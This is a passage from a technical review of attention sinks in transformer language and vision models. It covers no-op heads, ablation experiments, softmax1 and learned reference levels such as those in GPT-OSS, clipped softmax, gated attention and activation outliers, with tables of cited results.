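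Zeroing a head tests whether the model's performance depends on the head's output, but doesn't measure how large that output is. Zeroing may do no harm because the output was already close to zero, or because other heads supply the same information. For this head on Wikipedia text, a near-zero output is the more likely reason, because sink tokens usually have small value vectors.

### How many heads a model can lose

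In their MMLU experiments, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed many heads together, because deleting one head at a time does not show how many are off at once. They chose the heads separately for each question.

Their twelve rules come from six measurements, each used either as it is or relative to the average for the heads in the same layer:

| What the rule measures | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
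| Average attention to the first token | High |
| How widely each query spreads its attention | Narrowly |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the head's output | Short |

As a control, they also zeroed heads at random, since a large model may be able to lose some heads regardless of which ones they are. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, they could zero 19.5% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the intact model's when they chose the heads by relative output length, but only 1.5% when they chose them by attention to the first token.

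The 12% average across all 14 models comes from the best of the other eleven rules. Attention to the first token averaged only 4.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the 12% figure, because the researchers picked each model's best rule using the same exam. In three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, attention to the first token did slightly better than any other rule.

A head may still produce substantial output even if the model can work without it. Flagging 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required a cut-off of 46% of the layer's average output length, so heads just below the cut-off still write vectors almost half as long as the average. The 12% figure therefore counts heads that the model doesn't need to answer MMLU questions, some of which may not be performing a no-op.

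The share of removable heads in OLMo-2-7B rose from 8.3% to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, but the distributions of head scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning probably made the model's exam answers less sensitive to losing heads, rather than silencing more heads.

### Silence without a sink

A head can have a near-zero output without giving most of its attention to one token. Suppose a head reads 1,000 ordinary tokens and may also read some with null values. In each row below, the output's length is at most 0.05.

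| Type of head | Attention | Value vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One sink | 99% on the sink | Length 0 at the sink, 5 elsewhere |
| Ten null tokens | 9.9% on each null token | Length 0 at those ten, 5 elsewhere |
| Short values throughout | Any pattern | Length 0.05 everywhere |

With ten null tokens, no single token receives more than 10% of the attention. The head still needs a gap between the null tokens' logits and the ordinary tokens' logits. If the ten null tokens have equal logits, the gap must be about 9.2, compared with 11.5 for a single sink.

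A head's value vectors could all be short, whatever its logits, if its value matrix responds mainly to features that the text lacks, such as features of computer code when the text is a novel. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most successful rule used the average length of the value vectors relative to the layer, though it found only 5.8% of heads to be removable.

However, a rule based only on first-token attention also misses heads whose sink is another token. To flag 15% of OLMo-2's heads on MMLU with such a rule, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to include every head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention. Few of the model's heads can therefore have had a strong sink there, but they may have had sinks on other tokens. An earlier OLMo model used a full stop as a second sink. The results show that many removable heads lack a strong first-token sink, but not how many lack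 any sink.

### Changing the value at the sink

Zeroing a whole head cannot separate the effect of where it attends from the effect of the values it reads there. Fesser and colleagues tested these effects separately in pretrained vision transformers, comparing no-op sinks with what they call broadcast sinks, which add nearly the same substantial vector to every patch. They changed either the sink's value or the attention it received, then measured how much the patches' final vectors changed.

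| Change | Effect with a no-op sink | Effect with a broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the head's average sink value | Small | Much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Use a sink value from another image | Small | Much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large | Large |

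The experiment also included a control in which they zeroed the value of a token that was not a sink.

For no-op sinks, the results agree with the researchers' lemma and toy experiments. The large attention weight on the sink can produce a large update, as it does when the sink is given an ordinary value, but normally the update is small because the sink's value is close to zero.

Removing attention to the sink also tests the idea that negative logits switch a head off. In the toy experiments, Fesser and colleagues redistributed the sink's weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, which is equivalent to setting the sink's logit to minus infinity and leaving the other logits unchanged. If the sink had 99% of the attention, every other weight becomes 100 times as large. The vision experiment must have involved similar rescaling, because removing the weight on a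 near-zero value vector would otherwise have changed almost nothing.

Removing the sink therefore leaves the ordinary tokens' logits unchanged, however negative they are. The patches' final vectors still changed substantially, which would not have happened if low logits alone were enough to keep the head off. The head had been off because the other logits were far below the sink's and the sink had a null value.

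### Sinks that broadcast

Zeroing the vector that a broadcast sink supplies substantially changed the patches' final vectors, so the model depends on it. Since a vector from another image's sink was a fairly good replacement, the vector seems to be much the same for every image. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, a broadcast sink may therefore act mostly as a constant that the head adds to all patches, and carry little information about the image.

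The researchers used a toy task to show that attention can also carry information specific to the input. A two-layer model had to find one token among 32 and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers gave that token more than 90% of their attention. The researchers then either zeroed the token's value or replaced it with the value of the selected token from another sequence.

| Change to one layer | Error after changing layer 1 | Error after changing layer 2 |
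|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Zero the selected token's value | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Use the value from another sequence | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Zero another token's value | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Zeroing the value did more damage in the first layer, but only the second layer carried the content to be copied. When the second layer received the value from another sequence, the model's output changed in nearly the direction needed to copy that sequence's token instead (cosine similarity 0.94). The same swap had little effect in the first layer. Zeroing can therefore show that a model relies on a value without showing what the value contributes. The same caution applies to experiments that zero whole heads in language models.

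Some vision transformers include registers, extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any image patch. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers received nearly all the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most of the register sinks had near-zero values, but a smaller group broadcast a shared vector, so giving a model dedicated sink tokens does not ensure that every sink is a no-op.

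### Neurons that turn a head down

A head can switch off at one token and on at the next only if something about the current token changes the logit gap. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found single neurons in feed-forward networks that help change this gap. In the copy of GPT-2 medium they studied, the vector that BOS contributes is, for the median head, 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so more attention to BOS usually means a smaller output.

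When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector u to the current token's residual stream. A head in a later layer computes its query from that stream, so the neuron changes the query and with it every logit. If the neuron's activation is m and we ignore layer normalisation, the logit of token j changes by:

Δzⱼ = m (uW_Q) · kⱼ / √d

Gurnee and colleagues scaled each neuron's output weight vector u to length 1 and scored each pair of neuron and head by (uW_Q) · k, where k is the BOS token's key. A positive score means activating the neuron raises the BOS logit. They compared the scores with those of random directions, then examined the layer 4 neuron that scored highest for head 0 of layer 5.

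They measured the neuron's effect by removing its contribution from that head's input at the current token, while the rest of the model still received it. They did this at random tokens in the second half of each text, to avoid being misled by short contexts. Where the neuron had been active, removing it reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. The neuron therefore normally helps to switch the head off, and the researchers found similar effects for other neurons. A negative score suggests that an active neuron instead draws attention away from BOS and makes the head more active.

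The score does not settle whether the gap widens because the BOS logit rises or because the other logits fall. Three invented neurons show the difference, starting from a head that gives BOS half its attention:

| Change in BOS logit | Change in every other logit | BOS attention afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| +2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| +1.1 | −1.1 | 90% |
| +2.2 | +2.2 | 50% |

The first and third neurons would have the same score, but the third would have no effect, because its changes cancel in the softmax. The measured changes in attention rule out the third case for the neuron in layer 4. They do not distinguish the first case from the second, because Gurnee and colleagues report attention to BOS and the length of the output, but not changes in the other logits. Since they selected neurons for raising the BOS logit, a higher BOS logit probably accounts for at least part of the effect. Computing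 (uW_Q) · kⱼ for ordinary tokens too would show how much.

The sink's logit may often rise at the same time as many of the other logits fall. In the smaller version of GPT-2, position signals push the sink's key and later tokens' keys in largely opposite directions. If the same is true here, a neuron that turns the query towards the sink's key would cause both changes.

A neuron's activation, unlike the query bias, depends on the current token and its context, so the neuron can switch the head off for some queries and leave it on for others.

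Results about GPT-2's neurons may not carry over to newer language models, many of which have gated neurons. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream instead of using one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 gated models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They found that neurons that remove the direction they detect appeared mostly in the last few layers, whereas in GPT-2 they appear mostly in early layers.

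### The apostrophe head and the mixing of tokens

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B's first layer switches on and off within a single sentence. It attends to BOS at tokens that do not follow an apostrophe. In the example Barbero and colleagues plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS the shortest. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement. They observed the head's weights and values without intervening on it, but their observations match the results of interventions on other heads.

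Barbero and colleagues argue more broadly that idle heads limit mixing, the spread of information between tokens. They measure mixing by how much a small change in one token's initial vector changes another token's final vector. This sensitivity has an upper bound that depends on every route through the layers from the first token to the second. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it.

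A simplified example with one head per layer shows why sinks reduce the bound. If a route passes between ordinary tokens in three layers, with an attention weight of 0.5 in each, it contributes 0.5³ = 0.125. If sinks reduce each weight to 0.05, it contributes about 0.0001. However, the proof treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not cover cases where changing a word also changes where later heads attend.

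Barbero and colleagues found that a one-word change spread further through Gemma 7B without BOS. They also asked the model to add increasingly long lists of numbers. Without BOS, the tokens' final vectors stayed closer to their average than with it, and the difference grew with the length of the list.

Both results fit the mixing account, but removing BOS can disrupt a model badly. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in first position. Removing it eliminated nearly all the sinks and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity of about 15 to about 1,900). If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, some of the extra spread could occur because the model is failing in general.

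The mixing account is compatible with the no-op account. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe heads that attend mostly to BOS as performing approximate no-ops. The no-op account describes what a head does at a given token, and limiting mixing is one reason a deep network might benefit when many heads perform no-ops.

But the two accounts make different predictions about the sink's value vector. BOS cannot read any later token, so its vector is the same in every text. A head that attends almost entirely to BOS would therefore add nearly the same vector everywhere and pass almost no information between tokens, even if BOS had a long value vector. A no-op requires both the attention to BOS and BOS's short value vector, whereas limiting mixing explains only the attention.

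Fesser and colleagues replaced the null value of a no-op sink with an ordinary one. The attention weights in that head stayed the same, and the new value could pass on information from at most one token, but the patches' final vectors changed substantially. The null value therefore matters for a reason other than keeping many tokens from mixing. The experiment doesn't show why training produced a null value, because any unfamiliar vector might disrupt a trained model.

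If sinks help to limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave BOS at least 80% of their attention on average rose with size:

| Model | Layers | Share of heads with a strong BOS sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
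| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and much more common in those trained on longer texts, although all the models reached similar losses.

The no-op account could also explain these trends. Larger models may have more specialised heads that are rarely needed, and longer texts contain more tokens that a head should ignore. The near-absence of sinks at 128 tokens fits this account less well, because unrelated values cancel less effectively when averaged over short texts, so idle heads should need a sink more there. However, a single softmax head developed a sink in Ran-Milo's trigger task, where texts had only 16 tokens and there were no further layers in which mixing could build up. The need for a head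 to output almost nothing can therefore produce a sink by itself, and the pressure to limit mixing may help to explain why deep models have so many sinks.

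## Retraining with a fixed reference level in the softmax

In an ordinary softmax head, lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the attention weights. It does reduce them if the denominator contains an extra term that does not fall with the logits. Several groups have trained models with such a term, which lets a head assign unneeded attention to it instead of to a real token. If any heads switch off by pushing all their logits far below zero, they are most likely to be found in these models.

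The modified weights are:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The added logit z₀ is the reference level. It has no value vector, so any weight it takes adds nothing to the head's output, and the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. There are three common ways to set it:

| Design | Reference level z₀ | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax1 | Always 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator | Miller's proposal |
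| Learned number | One trained number per head, the same for every query | GPT-OSS |
| Learned extra key | q · k\* / √d, where k\* is a trained key with a zero value vector | Small research models |

GPT-OSS is a pair of language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the learned number lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has 2,304 such numbers.

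### The reference level works as a gate

Let L be the combined level of the real tokens' logits:

L = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The denominator is then exp(z₀) + exp(L). Multiplying and dividing the weight by exp(L) splits it into two factors:

aⱼ = [exp(zⱼ) / exp(L)] × [exp(L) / (exp(z₀) + exp(L))]

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is the same for every token and equals 1 / (1 + exp(z₀ − L)), which is the sigmoid function σ applied to L − z₀. The head's output is therefore:

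o = σ(L − z₀) × (output of ordinary attention)

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate on the whole head. When L equals z₀, the head writes half of its ordinary output. It writes 99% when L is 4.6 above z₀ and 1% when L is 4.6 below. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this identity for a learned number and notes that the gate does not change the tokens' weights relative to one another.

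The identity also removes the need to write new software for the modified softmax. Fast attention software already computes L, so *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) runs ordinary attention and multiplies the result by the gate.

### When negative logits do switch a head off

When four real tokens all have logits of −40, softmax1 gives them a total weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while an ordinary softmax gives each a quarter of the attention. Miller is therefore right that a head can abstain by making all its logits very negative with softmax1, the formula he proposed.

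The logits do not have to be anywhere near −40, though. A total weight of 1% requires L to be −4.6. If 1,000 tokens have equal logits, L is 6.9 higher than each of them, so each logit must be about −11.5. The same gap of 11.5 separated a null sink from 1,000 other tokens in an ordinary head, but here it is measured from a fixed zero.

A softmax1 head that gives its 1,000 tokens a total weight of 1% or less must have only negative logits, even if the logits are unequal. Each logit must be below about −4.6, because a single token at that level would receive 1% of the weight by itself. The average logit must be −11.5 or lower, because the average for a given total weight is highest when all the logits are equal.

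If z₀ is a learned number, the sign is open again. These heads all give 1,000 tokens a total weight of 1%:

| z₀ | Logit of each token |
|---|---|
| −5 | −16.5 |
| 0 (softmax1) | −11.5 |
| 11.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.5 |

The bottom head is dormant even though all its logits are well above zero. *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds trained biases to attention logits to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, makes the same point about GPT-OSS, where adding one bias to all the real tokens' logits changes the learned term's weight, but adding it to the learned term as well cancels the effect.

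A key bias b, which cancels in an ordinary softmax, can also act as a switch in these heads, because z₀ does not shift with the real logits. A query that points away from b lowers all the real logits by the same amount and turns the head down, while one that points towards b turns it up. With rotary encoding the shift varies with position, so the switch acts less evenly. Any large component that the keys share would work the same way.

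Training can now directly adjust the overall level of the logits, which it cannot do in an ordinary head. With a fixed z₀, raising all the real logits by a small amount raises the gate by g(1 − g) times that amount, where g is the gate's current value. If a smaller output would improve the model's predictions, gradient descent lowers the overall level of the logits. As before, the gradient shrinks as g approaches zero.

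Even with a fixed reference level z₀, switching off a head in a longer text requires logits further below z₀. GPT-OSS alternates between layers that read only the latest 128 tokens and layers that can read up to 131,072. To keep the total weight on the tokens at 1%, equal logits must be 9.4 below z₀ in the first kind of layer and 16.4 below it in the second at full length.

### A null-valued first token as a reference level

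In ordinary models, the attention sink's logit already plays nearly the same role as z₀. Suppose a head's sink is the first token, with a null value and logit s, and let c be the combined level of the other tokens' logits. Fu and colleagues apply the same algebra and find that the head's output is σ(c − s) times what it would be if the head could read only the other tokens.

In the worked example from the first section, the sink's logit is 4.6 and the other three are 0, so c is ln 3, or 1.1. The gate is σ(−3.5), about 0.03. Without the sink, the head would output the average of the other values, (4, 2.33), and the gate reduces this to about (0.12, 0.07). The rest of the head's output, about (0.10, 0), comes from the sink's value, which is small but not zero.

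An ordinary sink's logit can change from one query to the next, so the sink is more like a learned extra key than like softmax1 or the learned numbers in GPT-OSS.

The identity is exact only if the sink's value is zero. To see how much this matters, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in two pretrained models and measured each model's average score on nine benchmarks.

| Heads changed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
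|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 66.91 |
| Those giving the first token over 75% of their attention | 70.38 | 67.09 |
| All | 64.10 | 65.90 |

Zeroing the first token's value was harmless in heads with a strong sink, which supports treating the sink as a pure gate there. Changing all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by six points and its MMLU score from 75.4 to 50.3, although Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible. In some heads with weaker sinks, the first token's value must therefore contribute something the model uses.

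Fu and colleagues also used two-dimensional projections to examine the geometry of queries and keys. In ordinary models, queries cluster near the first token's key, and the other tokens' keys lie far from it. GPT-OSS does not show this split. This makes sense because an ordinary head must reserve a direction for its sink and keep other keys away from it. But such projections usually subtract the average vector first, so they cannot show whether a query's dot product with a key is positive or negative.

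### Moving the sink to an extra key

If heads use the first token only as a reference level, they should stop using it when they have a better one. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. They counted the heads with a sink on the first token or on an added key, again with a threshold of 30%.

| Design | Sink on the added key | Sink on the first token | Loss |
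|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token placed before every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned extra key with a learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned extra key with a zero value | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value added to the output, no extra key | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The extra key removed the first-token sink completely, even when its value vector was zero. Adding a value without a key had almost no effect. Su and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that a sink acts as an attention bias, a nearly constant vector that the head adds at every position. But a key with a zero value adds no vector, so that result fits the gate account better.

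About four times as many heads had a sink on the extra key as had one on the first token in the ordinary model. A possible reason is that the extra key is easier to use as a sink. It has no other function, whereas a model that uses the first token has to give a real token an unusual key and a null value.

Gu and colleagues then fixed the extra key's value at a non-zero vector, which the model could not change. As they made this vector longer, the sink moved back:

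| Length of the fixed value | Sink on the extra key | Sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 3.71 |

A second set of runs, with the fixed value pointing in another direction, followed the same trend. When the fixed value had length 20, attending to the extra key would add a large unwanted vector to the output. The model could still shrink the first token's value, so attending to the first token became the easier way to add little to the output. This is some of the strongest evidence that training selects a sink because its value is null, since the researchers changed only the fixed value and let the model learn everything else.

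The massive activations changed along with the sink. The first token's residual-stream vector was no longer unusually long in the model with an extra key whose value vector was zero, but it became so again as that fixed value vector was made longer. This supports the proposal by Bondarenko and colleagues that idle heads are a cause of outliers, at least at the sink token.

### Softmax1 and the blame for outliers

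Miller expected softmax1 to remove the outliers that make models hard to compress. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested it by training GPT-2 and Llama-style models from scratch. They also tested OrthoAdam, their version of the Adam training algorithm. Adam uses a separate step size for each parameter, which can favour particular entries of the residual stream. OrthoAdam avoids this by first rotating the gradients with a fixed random matrix.

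The results for GPT-2 with 130 million parameters show the effect of each change separately. The second column gives the share of query and head pairs for which the first token received the most attention. The next two columns give the largest activation, averaged over layers.

| Training | First token most attended | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | Perplexity |
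|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 | 22.9 |
| Softmax1, Adam | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 | 22.7 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 | 23.1 |
| Softmax1, OrthoAdam | 1.9% | 318 | 262 | 22.8 |

Softmax1 alone cut the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4% without making predictions worse. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 65% to 3.3%, but this comes from a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained with both softmax1 and OrthoAdam. Those figures are described there as a proportion of attention, but they are the share of pairs in which the first token ranked highest.

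Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated, and that softmax causes the sinks while Adam causes the outliers. However, their table suggests some connection, because softmax1 alone made the first token's largest activation six times smaller but barely changed those of other tokens. The first token's extreme activations therefore seem to depend heavily on its role as a sink, unlike the smaller outliers in other tokens.

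Adam does not fully explain the large activations either. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left the first token's largest activation at about 4,700 and other tokens' at about 1,600. Softmax1 alone reduced these to 1,340 and 1,229, and only the two changes together brought both down to about 160. This interaction is hard to explain if there are two separate problems, each fixed by one of the changes.

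The combination did help with compression. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 in 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578. For the version with both changes, perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

A second comparison found a weaker effect on sinks. In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) trained Llama-style models with 340 million parameters for 10,000 steps each, mainly to evaluate a different replacement for softmax. They measured sinks the same way as Gu and colleagues. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are, and is about 3 for a normal distribution.

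| Attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Kurtosis of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 6,453 |
| Softmax1 | 16.36% | 574 |
| Learned number per head | 8.78% | 1,800 |

Softmax1 halved the number of sinks here, whereas it almost removed them in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups measured sinks. If 16% of heads give the first token at least 30% of their attention, the average over all heads is at least about 5%, close to the 4% that Kaul and colleagues measured. The GPT-2 models also read at most 256 tokens at a time during training, while the Softpick models read up to 4,096. To keep its total weight at 1%, a softmax1 head needs logits of about −10.1 over 256 tokens and −12.9 over 4,096, so switching off without help from the first token may be somewhat harder in longer texts.

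In the last two rows, the learned number left fewer sinks than softmax1 but more extreme activations, which is further evidence that removing sinks does not by itself remove every outlier.

### Why some first-token sinks survive

Adding a reference level does not prevent a model from using the first token as a sink as well. If the first token has a null value and a logit s, the two combine into one reference level:

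ln(exp(z₀) + exp(s))

With softmax1 and s = 8, the combined level is almost exactly 8. A head that reads 1,000 other tokens can then be dormant when their logits are −3.5 instead of −11.5. This head also uses a reference level, but nearly all of it comes from the first token.

Large models with a learned sink term still seem to use the first token as a sink to some extent. Fu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model with such a term, can still give substantial attention to its first token. The evidence on GPT-OSS is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that its real tokens do not become sinks, and Fu and colleagues' plots show the same. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in the middle layers.

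GPT-OSS complicates these measurements because in half of its layers a token can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so later tokens in a longer text cannot attend to the first token. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that the lack of attention to the first token in those layers is forced and does not show that the model has stopped using it as a sink. The learned term is available in every layer. An average over all layers could therefore make first-token sinks look rarer than they are in the layers where they are possible.

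*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesizes that sinks survive in GPT-OSS because the learned term has no value vector, so a head cannot use it to add a constant vector and attends to the first token instead. This may be true of some heads, but a missing value vector cannot be enough to cause sinks, because Gu and colleagues' extra key also added no value vector to the output and left no first-token sinks.

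The ability to vary the reference level by query may matter more. In softmax1 and GPT-OSS, the level is the same for every query. A learned extra key and a real first token both have a logit that depends on the query, so the model can raise the reference level when a head should be silent and lower it when the head should write. As this explanation predicts, first-token sinks disappeared in the models with an extra key but survived to some degree in Zuhri and colleagues' models with a constant z₀. However, the two sets of models differed in size, data and training length, so a fair test would compare all the designs in one set-up.

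Fu and colleagues' overview lists GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 as the main released models with such a term, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models that use a separate trained gate. Most other open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, still use ordinary softmax.

In smaller models, the reference level brings a modest gain. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with and without a reference level, which was a learned number for each head. Adding it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 points and slightly improved prediction. They ran each setting only once, which leaves some doubt about differences this small, though the score rose at all three sizes.

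### Do raw logits turn negative in dormant heads?

A softmax1 head that switches off by putting most of its weight on the reference level must have negative logits. In Kaul and colleagues' models, the first token lost nearly all its attention and predictions did not get worse, which suggests that many formerly idle heads now switch off this way. But some of them might instead spread their attention so that the values cancel, or use another token as a sink. The paper reports neither the total weight on real tokens nor the logits, so it is unclear how many heads rely on the reference level.

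Fu and colleagues averaged the gate, σ(L − z₀), over many tokens for each head and found that many heads in both GPT-OSS models have very low averages. This means the combined level of their logits, L, is usually well below z₀. But the gate depends only on the difference between L and z₀, so a head with z₀ = 20 could have a low gate even if all its logits were positive.

None of the studies discussed here reports the learned values of z₀ in GPT-OSS or compares raw logits on dormant and active queries in a model with any of the three designs. Owen and colleagues come closest, but their maps for a GPT-2 model retrained with a learned extra key and value are averages over all heads.

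With softmax1, the attention weights alone would be enough to settle the matter, because the weight left over for the reference level fixes the absolute level of the logits. If W is the total weight on real tokens, then:

zⱼ = ln(aⱼ / (1 − W))

A token with a weight of 0.00001 in a head where W is 0.01 has a logit of about −11.5. For GPT-OSS, the same formula gives zⱼ − z₀, so finding zⱼ requires adding the head's learned z₀, which is in the released weights.

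## Retraining with clipping, gates or no normalisation

A fixed reference level lets a head put unneeded attention outside the text. Other designs change other parts of the calculation that might force idle heads towards extreme logits.

| Design | Change to ordinary attention | How a head can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped softmax | Small weights become exactly zero | Keep each ordinary token's weight below a cut-off |
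| Gated attention | A trained gate multiplies the head's output | Close the gate |
| Sigmoid attention | Each weight depends only on its own logit | Push every logit far below zero |
| Softpick | Tokens with negative logits get no weight | Make every logit negative |

### Clipped softmax

*Quantizable Transformers* blamed outliers on the fact that a softmax weight never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the range of the logits. To remove this cause, Bondarenko and colleagues stretched the softmax weights slightly and cut off whatever fell outside the range from 0 to 1:

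clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) × aⱼ + γ, 0, 1)

Here aⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight, γ is zero or slightly negative, and ζ is 1 or slightly more. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero.

In the four-token example from the first section, the three ordinary tokens each had a weight of 0.01. Clipping sets these weights to zero and leaves the sink with 0.97, so the length of the head's output falls from 0.23 to about 0.1. Clipping would zero the ordinary tokens' weights whenever the sink's logit exceeded theirs by more than 3.45.

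Clipping also stops the gradient through a token's weight once that weight falls below the cut-off, because a small change in the token's logit then leaves the weight at zero. The change still affects the sink's weight slightly, but this hardly matters if the sink's value is null, so almost no gradient remains to widen the gap further.

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with several values of γ. The second column below is calculated for a sink and 127 other tokens with equal logits, because the training passages had up to 128 tokens.

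| γ | Gap at which the other weights reach zero | Largest activation | Perplexity at full precision | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | Infinite | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| −0.003 | 5.3 | 688 | 4.46 | 636 |
| −0.005 | 4.3 | 407 | 4.44 | 75 |
| −0.01 | None needed | 198 | 4.35 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | None needed | 39 | 4.37 | 4.54 |
| −0.03 | None needed | 20 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

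At γ = −0.03, kurtosis also fell from 3,076 to 80. Clipping large weights to exactly one had little effect on the largest activation, so the benefit evidently came from letting heads give some tokens a weight of exactly zero.

This is the strongest test of the claim that the range keeps widening, but the table complicates the explanation. If outliers grew because training pushed attention weights towards exactly zero, a γ of −0.003 should have removed most of them, since it lets weights reach zero at a logit gap of only 5.3. But the largest activation barely changed at that setting. It fell furthest once γ was below about −0.008, where even uniform attention over 128 tokens is clipped to zero, so a head can switch off with all its logits equal. This suggests that the outliers in BERT helped to produce the gap, even when it was moderate.

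But the calculation assumes equal logits, and a token that partly matches the query would need a wider gap. Results from a small vision transformer also fit the original explanation better. A γ of −0.003 cut that model's largest activation from 359 to 69, even though uniform attention over the image's 197 tokens would not be clipped to zero and a sink would still need a logit gap of about 4.9.

Clipping failed in OPT-125m, a language model that generates text from left to right. Weight decay on the learned scales in the normalisation layers reduced the largest activation from 340 to 88. Adding clipping reduced it further to 63, but raised kurtosis from 2,080 to about 19,700, and the model still converted poorly to 8 bits. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. One possibility is that a query near the start of a text can attend to only a few tokens, so each gets a sizeable weight. With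 the γ they selected, clipping sets uniform attention weights to zero only when a query can attend to at least 44 tokens, so earlier queries would still need a sink. In BERT and the vision transformer, every query can attend to the whole input.

All these activation figures come from the outputs of attention layers. They are consistent with a narrower range of logits, but a head could keep a wide range by using larger query and key weights. They also don't show the logits' sign, because clipped softmax, like ordinary softmax, gives the same output when the same constant is added to every logit.

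### A separate off switch

Bondarenko and colleagues also tried a gate, which multiplies the head's output at each token by a number between 0 and 1:

output = σ(G(x)) × (output of ordinary attention)

G is a small trained function, and x is the part of the current token's vector assigned to that head (64 entries in BERT). G(x) has to be about −4.6 to reduce the head's output to 1% of its size. A negative number therefore switches this head off, but it is the gate's input, not an attention logit.

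In OPT-125m, where clipping had failed, a gate cut the largest activation from 340 to about 36 without the extra weight decay, and slightly improved perplexity. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, it cut the largest activation from 428 to 67. Converting this larger model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 12.1 to 990 without the gate and from 12.2 to 30 with it, so some harmful outliers remained even with the gate.

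*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gates at a much larger scale. Its main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate takes the current token's whole normalised vector as input. In the best version, every entry of every head's output has its own gate.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
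|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before attention mixes them | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Trained, but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

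The sink disappeared only when the gate could nearly close. The gate in the last row could not go below 0.5, so it could at most halve a head's output, and it left the sink almost unchanged. It still improved perplexity, probably because any gate makes the calculation more flexible.

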